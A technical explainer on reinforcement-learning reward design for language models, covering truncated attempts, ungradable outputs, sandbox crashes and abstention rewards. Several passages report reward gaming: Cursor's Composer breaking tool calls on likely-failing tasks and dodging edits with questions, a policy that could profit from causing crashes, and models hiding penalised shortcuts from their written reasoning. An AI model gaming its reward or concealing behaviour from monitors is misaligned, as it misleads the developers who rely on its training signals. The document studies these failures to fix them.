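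An average weight far from 1 is a warning sign, but an average near 1 doesn't show that the estimate is reliable. Suppose one of 10,000 records has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have 0.9. The average is almost exactly 1, yet a single record accounts for a tenth of the total weight. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends calculating the effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², and rejecting the estimate if this is below 1% of the number of records in the log. In this example the effective sample size is about 99, just under the limit of 100, so the estimate would be rejected.

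Normalising can't supply information about actions that the old policy never took. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) warns that a learning algorithm can then raise its estimated reward by moving probability away from the logged actions, which shrinks the sum of the weights. Suppose a new policy in the coin example takes an untried action C 99% of the time and A 1% of the time. However often C actually succeeds, the self-normalised estimate is 0.57, the average for A, and the ordinary estimate is 0.008, because it treats C as always failing.

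## How should an attempt that was cut off be scored?

A robot that is still walking when a time limit stops it would have earned more reward if it had continued. Training code that treats the limit as a real ending counts that later reward as zero. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) worked out when this zero is correct and what should replace it when it isn't. A similar problem arises when a language model's answer reaches a length limit, and researchers disagree about how to score those answers.

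### Time limits inside and outside the task

Many algorithms estimate the value of a situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. They often learn these values by bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to improve another. After a step that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous situation towards a target:

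target = r, if the task itself has ended

target = r + γ · (estimated value of s′), otherwise

Pardo and colleagues argue that when a time limit is used only for training, the target at the cutoff should bootstrap, meaning it should include a prediction of the rewards that would have followed. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright and could walk forever, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The value of walking is then 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. At the last step before the limit, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but code that treats the limit as an ending counts the unseen rewards as zero and uses a target of 1.

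The zero is correct if the limit is part of the task, for example when the robot has to get as far as possible in 300 steps. The agent then needs the remaining time as an input. Otherwise it can't distinguish a situation with 200 steps left from the same situation with two left, and it learns an average that fits neither.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate both cases with a grid that has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and every attempt stops after three steps. An agent that knows how many steps remain learns to walk to a goal within reach and otherwise to stay put. An agent without that information heads for the nearest goal even when it can't get there in time. The limit interrupts a third of its steps, so for cells that aren't next to a goal it learns

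value of a cell = −1 + ⅔ · γ · (value of the next cell)

If the limit exists only for training, the agent should count the next cell's value every time, which replaces ⅔ with 1. The table shows both versions, with γ = 0.99, for a cell two steps from the small goal and six steps from the large one.

| Treatment of the time limit | Value of heading for the small goal | Value of heading for the large goal |
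|---|---|---|
| A real ending, with no information about time left | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| An interruption, with bootstrapping | 17.8 | 41.7 |

With bootstrapping, the agent learns to head for the large goal, even though no attempt that starts in this cell lasts long enough to reach it. This works because other attempts start closer to the goal, and bootstrapping passes their value estimates back to this cell.

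In another experiment, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained on attempts limited to a few hundred steps. With bootstrapping at the limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When the limit was part of the task and Hopper could see the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which would have made it fall if the simulation had continued.

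Wrong targets at the limit can also make old data misleading. As an agent improves, it reaches the time limit in different places, so its stored experience contradicts its new experience. In a larger grid with a 200-step limit, learning from a large store of past steps made an agent much worse if it didn't bootstrap at the limit. When the agent did bootstrap there, the size of the store made almost no difference.

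An algorithm can treat the two kinds of ending differently only if the software reports which one occurred. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of training environments that separates termination from truncation, which its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly do. The paper's example is a car that has to complete a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent can cross the line in a way that would make it crash a moment later. If it counts as truncation, the agent drives as though the race will continue, which is safer but earns less reward in the race itself.

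### Length limits for language models

A language model trained on maths problems usually gets its whole reward for the final answer, which a truncated attempt never reaches.

In principle, the pipeline could bootstrap here too, by predicting the final reward from the unfinished text. But Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and these are probably harder to get for text. A robot in mid-stride at step 300 of one attempt was in much the same position at step 100 of another, so the algorithm has data on what comes next. If every proof attempt is cut off at 8,000 tokens, though, the pipeline has no data on how a proof still unfinished at that point would turn out.

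Developers have mostly chosen between penalising truncated answers, masking them, and applying a penalty that grows as an answer nears the limit. *DAPO* (2025) describes experiments with all three on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and any other answer −1. Truncated answers were penalised by default, which could punish sound reasoning just for being long. Masking them raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

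The gradual penalty came later. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, it starts at 16,384 tokens and grows evenly:

length penalty = −(length − 16,384) / 4,096

The pipeline adds this penalty to the reward for correctness. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and a correct answer that barely fits scores 0. An answer that runs into the limit scores −2, compared with −1 for a short wrong answer. Because the penalty is gradual, it also lowers the scores of long answers that finish, so the policy gets a training signal about length before its answers reach the limit. Adding the penalty to a version that already included masking and one other change raised the score from 38% to 41%.

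The gain from masking is too large to be sampling noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard deviation at about 1.2 points for AIME 2024 scores averaged over 32 answers per problem, as in *DAPO*. The 3-point gain from the gradual penalty is less certain. Neither figure accounts for differences between training runs. The experiment also added one technique at a time, so it doesn't show how much masking contributes to the final system.

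### Later tests disagree

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA compared masking with a negative reward at four length limits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths in stages, raising the limit from about 8,000 tokens (8K) to 16K, 24K and 32K. At each stage, the masking and penalty runs started from the same model. Masking helped noticeably at 8K, where about 30% of answers initially exceeded the limit. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained with the penalty did better. The table gives the scores after the 32K stage, including those on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

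| Test | Masked, answers up to 32K | Penalised, answers up to 32K | Masked, answers up to 64K | Penalised, answers up to 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

On AIME 2024, the difference of 1.2 points at 32K is only slightly larger than the sampling noise, since each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7. But the penalised model scored higher in all eight comparisons, and it led by about 3 points on the newer programming test. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty teaching the model to write more concisely. They had reason to expect the opposite at 64K, because an earlier project, DeepCoder, had suggested that masking helps a model use longer limits.

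Even the result at 8K is disputed. Liu and colleagues note that another project, Skywork-OR1, saw no clear benefit from masking at that limit.

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports worse problems in training a 32-billion-parameter model to fix reported faults in software projects. The model reads files, edits code and runs tests for up to 150 turns before it submits a fix. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns, tokens or time without a submission. Giving these attempts a reward of zero made the average training reward fall until training collapsed. The team then tried masking them, which the earlier DeepSWE project had recommended for stability, and training collapsed again.

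Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement with DeepSWE to different starting points. DeepSWE began reinforcement learning without a preparatory stage and used relatively simple tasks, while the SWE-Master model had first learned from a large set of long worked examples. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from either masking or the gradual penalty. He and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and applied the rest of the *DAPO* recipe. Masking produced the longest answers, probably because answers over the limit were not penalized. The gradual penalty produced the shortest answers, which the researchers think limited exploration.

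The settings of that penalty may explain part of the result. In *DAPO*, it applied to the last fifth of the allowed length. He et al. applied it to the last 2,048 tokens of a limit that was normally 3,072, so it would have started after only a third of the limit. They also scored wrong answers 0 instead of −1, so a correct answer that only just fit would score the same as a short wrong one.

A truncated answer's weight also depends on how the pipeline averages over answers of different lengths. Suppose a group contains seven answers of 2,000 tokens and one that stops at an 8,000-token limit. The original form of GRPO averages within each answer first, so the truncated answer gets an eighth of the total weight. The final version of *DAPO* weights every token equally, so the truncated answer gets 8,000 / 22,000, or 36%, and a wrong score for it does more damage. He et al. also show that long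 answers contribute the noisiest updates, and their method reduces this noise by giving long answers less weight. Combined with some of the other *DAPO* techniques, it reached 91% on CountDown and clearly outperformed both treatments of truncated answers.

### When the baseline ignores truncated attempts too

GRPO uses the group's average as the baseline, while proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the baseline. The policy is called the actor. Zhou and colleagues derive their result about masking truncated attempts for both networks as follows.

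Let C mean that an attempt finishes, P(C) the probability of finishing, and V_C the average reward of finished attempts, E[R | C]. As before, g is the parameter change that makes an attempt more probable. If the critic learns only from finished attempts, an accurate critic predicts V_C. The policy also trains only on finished attempts, so its expected update is

E[(R − V_C) · g | C] = E[R · g | C] − V_C · E[g | C]

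To see what this update maximises, we can write V_C as a fraction, with the sum of probability times reward over all finished attempts on top and P(C) below. The quotient rule from calculus gives its gradient, the direction in which V_C rises fastest:

∇V_C = ∇(sum of probability × reward over finished attempts) / P(C) − V_C · ∇P(C) / P(C)

The gradient of an attempt's probability is that probability times g, so the first term is E[R · g | C] and ∇P(C) / P(C) is E[g | C]. The right-hand side is then identical to the policy's update. Training therefore maximises the average reward of finished attempts without directly encouraging the policy to finish.

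Suppose a policy can answer briefly or at length. Brief answers finish within the limit 95% of the time, and half of those are correct, so they solve 47.5% of problems. Long answers finish 40% of the time, and 80% of those are correct, so they solve 32%. Training that masks cut-off attempts for both networks still favours long answers, because it compares only the accuracy of finished answers, 50% against 80%.

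Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. With both networks masked, the average reward of finished attempts rose, but the share of truncated attempts approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low. Anyone who watched only the scores of finished attempts would have thought training was going well. In a second experiment, on maths problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, truncation also rose and overall scores fell.

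Their remedy is to mask truncated attempts for the actor only. The critic then predicts V, the average reward of all attempts, and the policy's expected update becomes

∇V_C + (V_C − V) · ∇log P(C)

The second term pushes the policy to finish whenever finished attempts earn more than the overall average. If every truncated attempt scores c, then

V_C − V = (1 − P(C)) · (V_C − c)

so the push grows with the share of truncated attempts. The same algebra shows that training on every attempt, truncated ones included, gives a push of V_C − c. The table compares the rules when finished attempts earn 0.6 on average and truncated ones score 0. The figures measure the push to finish relative to the push for better finished answers.

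| Rule for truncated attempts | 5% truncated | 30% truncated | 90% truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on them with a reward of 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mask them for the actor only | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Mask them for both networks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking only the actor therefore discourages truncation very little while it is rare, but strongly once it becomes common. The derivation treats each attempt as a single choice and assumes an accurate critic. In practice, PPO updates every token separately, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the exact result may not hold in that case.

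In the programming experiment, masking only the actor gave the highest overall reward of the three rules and less truncation than masking both networks. With no masking, training collapsed repeatedly. But even with actor-only masking, two of three programming runs and the maths run eventually collapsed. Zhou and colleagues attribute these collapses to the critic, because prompts with highly variable rewards dominate its updates. When they gave those prompts less weight and updated the critic in smaller batches, none of three programming runs collapsed.

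### Can the findings be reconciled?

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how many attempts hit the limit and how many of those would have succeeded with a higher one. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied the two factors separately.

Pardo and colleagues' distinction between a limit outside the task and a limit inside it fits Liu and colleagues' results fairly well. The 8K limit applied only in training, since the model was tested with answers of up to 32K tokens. Many of the truncated answers might have been correct with more room, so a negative reward was often wrong. In the last stage, the training limit matched the main test's limit, so an answer that was too long in training would also have failed the test. The tests at 64K, where the limits no longer matched, partly support this reading. The penalised model's lead shrank to 0.6 and 0.3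 points on the two maths tests, but it did not shrink on the newer programming test.

The pressure to finish within the limit may also matter. If few answers reach a 32K limit, actor-only masking gives the policy almost no reason to be concise, while a penalty keeps the full pressure. That would explain why the penalised model wrote shorter answers. Masking also produced the longest answers in He and colleagues' test, which suggests that it applies less pressure.

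Masking amounts to giving a truncated attempt the baseline reward, which is probably too generous in most cases. In attempts that Song and colleagues generated for four sets of programming tasks, success became less likely as the number of turns rose. Attempts that reach the limit are therefore likely to be worse than average even with more time. A reward of zero is too harsh, because some of these attempts would eventually succeed. The tighter the limit, the larger the error from a zero reward and the smaller the error from masking.

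The choice of baseline is harder to compare across studies. Hugging Face's form of masking keeps truncated answers in the group average, which corresponds to masking only the actor. *DAPO* describes masking the loss of truncated answers, which suggests that it does the same. If so, its gain of 6 points doesn't conflict with Zhou and colleagues' experiments, in which masking both networks failed.

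Two results remain unexplained. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Zhou and colleagues' best score on AIME 2024 was 64.1% without masking and 60.7% with actor-only masking, whereas Liu and colleagues found that masking helped at about the same limit. Zhou and colleagues had only one run of each kind, and they used PPO and a different model. The other unexplained result is the collapse in Song and colleagues' masked run. Attempts also grew longer in their stable run, so growing length alone can't have caused the collapse.

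### Grading the unfinished work

Song and colleagues obtained the missing label by testing the code from attempts that had run out of budget, and found that 24.3% of these attempts had already fixed the fault. The agent had run out of budget because it kept checking its work or had written tests too strict for its own fix to pass. Giving truncated attempts a reward of zero therefore taught the model that some correct fixes were failures. Since 20% of attempts were truncated, it also lowered the average recorded reward by about 0.20 × 0.243, or 0.05.

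Their pipeline now submits whatever code exists when the budget runs out. If that code passes the tests, the attempt earns 0.5 instead of the 1 for a voluntary submission. Using up the whole budget therefore raises the expected reward only if the extra work more than doubles the chance of a correct fix. An agent that is 30% sure of its code should submit it unless working until the budget runs out would raise that chance above 60%.

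With this rule, the training reward rose steadily, and the model's success rate on a standard test of software repairs went from 57.8% before reinforcement learning to 61.4% after. In tests with a limit of 150 turns, the model most often used 120 to 140, so it did not learn to finish early. The agent also receives a count of the remaining turns after every turn, information that Pardo and colleagues recommend providing when a limit is part of the task. Song and colleagues did not measure how much the forced submission, the half reward and the turn count each contributed.

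Forced submission works well for software because a partly finished repair is still a program that the tests can run. A maths pipeline could also ask the model for its best answer at the limit, but half a calculation often doesn't contain one.

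## What does a model learn when ungradable output is dropped or scored zero?

A model can make an output ungradable with one malformed line, whereas running into a length limit usually takes thousands of tokens. While training on live use, Cursor's Composer made invalid tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, and the pipeline discarded them. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

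### When does breaking a tool call pay?

A discarded example acts like one with an advantage of zero, so a model gains from a broken call only when the expected reward on that task is below the baseline.

Suppose a satisfied user is worth +1 and a dissatisfied one −1. If Composer satisfies 60% of users overall, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. On a hard request with a 20% chance of success, the expected reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The table shows how the choice of baseline would affect training on that request.

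| Baseline | Expected advantage of a genuine attempt | Does a discarded call pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | Yes |
| Average over all requests (0.2) | −0.8 | Yes |
| Expected reward on this request (−0.6) | 0 | No |

Cursor does not publish the baseline it uses for live training. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated training with several attempts at each prompt, so the group average approximates the expected reward on that task. A live request normally gets only one attempt, so live training probably needs a different baseline. A baseline shared across tasks, or no baseline at all, would produce broken calls that cluster on tasks the model is likely to fail. Even a task-specific baseline would leave an incentive to break off an attempt that has started badly.

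The fix also depends on the reward assigned to negative examples, which Jackson and colleagues don't report. In this example, a reward of 0 for a broken call would still be higher than the −0.6 from a genuine attempt. If a broken call gets −1, a genuine attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to exploit its reward, because they are stricter than a benchmark. That protection works only if the users' reactions reach the training data. Broken calls presumably annoyed people, but the pipeline discarded their reactions when it dropped those examples.

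### Questions in place of edits

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward comes from the edits it makes, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

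Cursor hasn't explained the quirk, but one mechanism that would produce it is a baseline averaged only over replies with edits. Suppose the chance of a good edit is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across requests, and a good edit earns 1 and a bad one 0. If Composer edits every time, the average reward is 0.5, so training discourages edits with less than a 50% chance of being good. Once those are gone, the average rises to 0.75, so training discourages edits below 75%, then those below 87.5%, and the editing rate keeps halving. If asking a question earned a fixed reward of 0.3 instead, Composer would edit whenever its chance of a good edit was above 30%, and the editing rate would settle at 70%.

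In a live comparison, this kind of training raised the rate at which Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor doesn't give separate figures for the two fixes.

A penalty can also teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up. If training penalises the shortcuts a model mentions in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking those shortcuts without mentioning them.

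### Three causes of a missing grade

With automatic grading, a grade can be missing because the grader can't read the reference answer, because it can't read the model's answer, or because the test environment crashed. If the code records all of these as 0, the model learns something different in each case.

| What failed | Attempts affected | What a score of 0 teaches, if a correct answer earns 1 |
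|---|---|---|
| Reading the reference answer | Every attempt at the prompt | Nothing, because all the advantages are zero |
| Reading the model's answer | Attempts in that format | To write answers that the grader can read |
| The test environment | Whichever attempts it was testing | To avoid answers that may be correct |

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a maths checker that returns None "to skip the example" when it cannot read the reference answer. The trainer does in effect skip the example if no other reward function scores the attempts. But many pipelines also reward correct formatting. The formatting scores are then the only rewards for that prompt, so the policy trains on format alone.

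Whether a reference answer is readable depends on the parser. *Fix accuracy reward for math* (lewtun, 2025), a change to the open-source training project Open-R1, made the code better at reading reference answers as plain as "6" and replaced the reward given when parsing failed.

Scoring an unreadable answer zero is usually fair, because the model controls the format. But a grader can also miss a correct answer by checking too little of the output. The checker in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* reads only the last 300 characters of a solution and returns either 1.0 or 0.0, so a model that gives the right answer and then explains it for another paragraph can score the same as one that gets it wrong.

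### Crashes and timeouts

In Bytedance's code for testing programs in a sandbox (an isolated environment), any unhandled error sets the score to 0.0. The code saves the error message separately, so a developer could find these cases later, but the score is the same as for a program that failed its tests. verl, an open-source training library, lets developers set a time limit for scoring, and an attempt also gets 0.0 if scoring it takes longer.

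One such zero can have a large effect. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy problem are correct, but the sandbox crashes on one. The scores average 0.875 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so the crashed attempt gets an advantage of about −2.5 and the others get +0.35. Without the crash, all eight advantages would have been zero. Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation in its simulated training, because doing so greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when all attempts are equally correct. Without that division, the crashed attempt's advantage would be −0.875.

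If crashes happen at random, these errors mostly cancel out over many groups and only add noise. They do lasting harm if some kinds of correct solution crash the sandbox more often than others, for example because those solutions use more memory. Timeouts are hard to classify because the cause may be a busy server or an infinite loop in the model's program, and a zero is correct only if the program caused the timeout.

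verl-omni's *Reward Interface* describes a different default, for a service that scores audio. If a request fails, the code retries twice, after half a second and then a further second. It raises an error if the service still fails or returns no scores, so a developer has to decide what to do about the missing grade.

In some pipelines, returning None after a crash is worse than returning 0, though it looks safer. The example in Hugging Face's manual gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a grader with this scale returned None after a crash, the trainer could count it as 0, halfway between right and wrong. On a hard problem with one correct attempt, six wrong ones and one crash, the group's average reward is (1 − 6 + 0) / 8 = −0.625. The crashed attempt's reward is then 0.625 above average, so training makes it more probable. A policy that can cause crashes would gain by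 causing them on hard problems.

A developer could miss this in the logs. Hugging Face's code leaves out None values when it records the average for each reward function, so the average in the example is −5/7, or −0.71. If three of the six wrong attempts became crashes, it would rise to −2/4, or −0.5, without any more correct answers. The trainer also logs a total reward that counts the crashes as 0, but this would rise too, from −0.625 to −0.25. The developer would have to count the missing grades to see the problem.

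When a tool fails during an attempt, the same code avoids Composer's problem by giving the model the error message as the tool's reply and letting the attempt continue, so it can still be graded. The code also logs the share of tool calls that fail, which would show a habit like Composer's. But this share includes both calls to tools that don't exist and crashes inside tools that the model called correctly.

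In its simulated training, Cursor penalizes some poor tool calls, such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. Its team also watches for new habits in the model and sometimes adds rewards to counter them. The model once began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and another time it used only the terminal.

### Correct answers marked wrong

A grader can also return a wrong grade, which leaves no gap in the data. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues graded answers to short factual questions by matching them against a list of accepted answers. They then reviewed 150 responses, 24 of which were abstentions. Of the 62 that the grader had marked wrong, 40 were correct, 19 were wrong and 3 were unclear. All 64 that it had marked correct were correct.

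All the grader's mistakes in this sample went in one direction, but these numbers don't give an overall error rate because the team sampled set categories of response instead of drawing at random from all responses. ChatGPT proposed the labels, and one person reviewed them with the accepted answers in view. Replacing the grader with a language model would not have been a simple solution. In an earlier phase of the project, a model acting as judge got only 44 of 56 test cases right (79%), and the team required 90%.

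If the grader rejects the same share f of every kind of correct answer, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p(1 − f) on average. Answers then stay ranked by accuracy, as they do under zero fill when propensities are equal. If f depends on the format, the ranking can change. For example, an answer with an 80% chance of being correct earns 0.56 on average if the grader recognizes only 70% of correct answers in its format. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.60 if the grader always recognizes its format.

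A model's accuracy can rise during training because it has learned the format the grader accepts, even if it hasn't become better at the task. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, a small exploratory study of one 0.5-billion-parameter model, points out that most open pipelines use the same function to extract answers, set rewards and report accuracy.

### What is "I don't know" worth?

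When a model answers "I don't know", the grader can read the response, but the developer has to choose its value. Let C, W and A be the rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and abstaining. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering pays when p·C + (1 − p)·W is greater than A, which gives

p > (A − W) / (C − W)

Many tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such grading helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

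Kalai and colleagues propose keeping 1 for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, but deducting t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. The formula above then gives

threshold = [t/(1 − t)] / [1 + t/(1 − t)] = t

so answering pays only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. They want each test to state the threshold in its instructions. Otherwise a cautious model and a bold one could each come out ahead, depending on a penalty that neither had seen.

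Training experiments by Terven and colleagues partly support this argument about incentives. In an earlier phase of their project, they trained two versions of each of three models, one with the 1-or-0 rule and one with a penalty for errors, then evaluated both with the penalty. The versions trained with the penalty did better in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. Some advantage was likely, since they were evaluated with the kind of scoring used in their training. In five of the six combinations, they still scored slightly below zero, the score a model would get by never answering.

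### An experiment with the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave abstention its own reward and varied the size of that reward. They trained two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion), on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The threshold column follows from the formula above, and the other columns give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

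| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The thresholds explain much of the pattern. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which is enough to break even at −0.5, and neither model abstained there. Before training and without the option to abstain, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 68%. A threshold of 50% is above Granite's average and below Qwen's, which fits the large gap in how often they abstained.

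Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be off by up to 10 points. Even so, Granite's total abstention at a reward of 0.3 looks excessive. When abstaining earned 0, it answered about 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right. Answers that accurate would earn 0.43 on average, more than the 0.3 for abstaining. Training may not have corrected this because once all eight attempts in a group are "I don't know", every advantage is zero, so the policy can't learn that answering would earn more.

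On maths problems without answer options, Granite instead abstained too rarely. It abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, and never after training with a reward of −0.25. Training can't reinforce a response that the model almost never produces, so the team added a preparatory stage in which the model learned from examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know".

With the preparatory stage and a reward of −0.5, the model got 35% of the maths problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Jha and colleagues note that wrong answers fell by half compared with the untrained model, while correct answers fell by about 10 points. But the model trained without the preparatory stage got 66% right. The abstaining model was right on only 57% of the problems it answered, so it doesn't seem to have learned which problems to skip.

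### Why the penalty can cancel out

In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues used a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' rule, which gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If every attempt in a group gives an answer, each reward is either 1 − t or 0 − t. The group average also contains −t, so subtracting it removes t from every advantage, and the policy trains as if there were no penalty.

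The penalty has a direct effect only in groups that contain both answers and abstentions. If a model abstains on 5% of its attempts at a question, about 34% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of four contain at least one abstention. Terven and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each group size. The model trained with groups of eight scored 0.008 points per question higher, but the 99% interval for the difference ran from −0.023 to +0.034. Tests of two other training changes were also inconclusive.

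The best results came from leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate model to predict whether each answer was right. The system then showed only answers whose predicted chance of being right was above the threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 31% of the questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. The versions trained by reinforcement learning answered 28% to 46% and got 22% to 31% of those wrong. The separate model learns from a grade for every answer, so it doesn't depend on the answering model trying out abstention.

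On a second set, NQ-Open, this system still scored below zero, so never answering would have been better. Grading errors may be part of the reason. If the grader wrongly rejects a share f of correct answers, answering improves the expected score only when p(1 − f) > t. With f = 30% and t = 75%, even an answer certain to be correct does not meet this condition. When Terven and colleagues corrected the grades they had reviewed, the score rose from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering helped.

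### Choosing a value for showing nothing

Cursor also makes Tab, which suggests edits as a programmer types. Its counterpart to "I don't know" is to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training rule with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for a suggestion with acceptance probability p is

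0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion pays when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The value of showing nothing is part of what sets this threshold. Lowering it from 0 to −0.05 would bring the threshold down to 20%. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Another approach is to filter the model's suggestions without changing the model. According to an analysis that the Tab post cites, GitHub Copilot did this in 2022 with a small model that took 11 inputs and blocked suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself, so that the filtering could use what the model had already learned about code.

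The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The fall in suggestions therefore came almost entirely from ones that users would have rejected. The post doesn't separate the effect of the reward from other differences between the two models.

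Tab's rule still requires a way to detect when a user has rejected a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press the Tab key within ten seconds. Users who take longer than that to read a suggestion are counted as rejecting it, even if they would have accepted it. If users would accept 30% of long suggestions but a third of those acceptances take more than ten seconds, the recorded rate is 20%. With Cursor's example rewards, the model would learn to stop showing long suggestions, even though their true acceptance rate is above the threshold for showing them.

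## Which corrections recover the intended objective, and what must they assume?

Propensity weighting, doubly robust estimates and positive-unlabelled losses all need an estimate of how likely each output was to get feedback. Chatbot logs rarely provide one, because a silent user may dislike the reply or may never press feedback buttons. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes ImplicitRM, a method that aims to estimate both satisfaction and willingness to react from the same log.

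### How ImplicitRM divides the silent users

The method assumes that a user gives positive feedback, such as copying an answer, only when satisfied with the reply and also willing to act. For a given reply x, let s be the chance that the user is satisfied and a the chance that the user is willing to act. If the two are independent once x is known, then

P(feedback | x) = s · a

Feedback therefore comes only from satisfied users who were willing to act. Silence can come from three other groups. The table gives each group's share of the silent users, with an example for s = 0.8 and a = 0.1.

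| Group | Share of silent users | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, unwilling to act | s(1 − a) / (1 − sa) | 78% |
| Dissatisfied, willing to act | (1 − s)a / (1 − sa) | 2% |
| Dissatisfied, unwilling to act | (1 − s)(1 − a) / (1 − sa) | 20% |

ImplicitRM treats each silent case in this example as 78% satisfied and 22% dissatisfied. Its loss is

loss = −w · log ŝ − (1 − w) · log(1 − ŝ)

where ŝ is the predicted satisfaction. The weight w is 1 if feedback arrived and otherwise the estimated chance that a silent user is satisfied, here 0.78. Counting silence as a negative would set w to 0 for every silent case.

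Nobody knows s and a in advance, so two small neural networks estimate them using the output of one frozen language model. Training alternates between dividing the silent cases according to the current estimates and updating the networks to fit that division.

### How well it did

The researchers used three datasets with a score for every response: HelpSteer (helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall scores from GPT-4) and PKU-SafeRLHF (potential harm). They split the scores at the median into "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", then hid labels to imitate silent users. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

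| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Standard positive-unlabelled loss | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| ImplicitRM, assuming no silent user is satisfied | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| ImplicitRM, willingness network frozen | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

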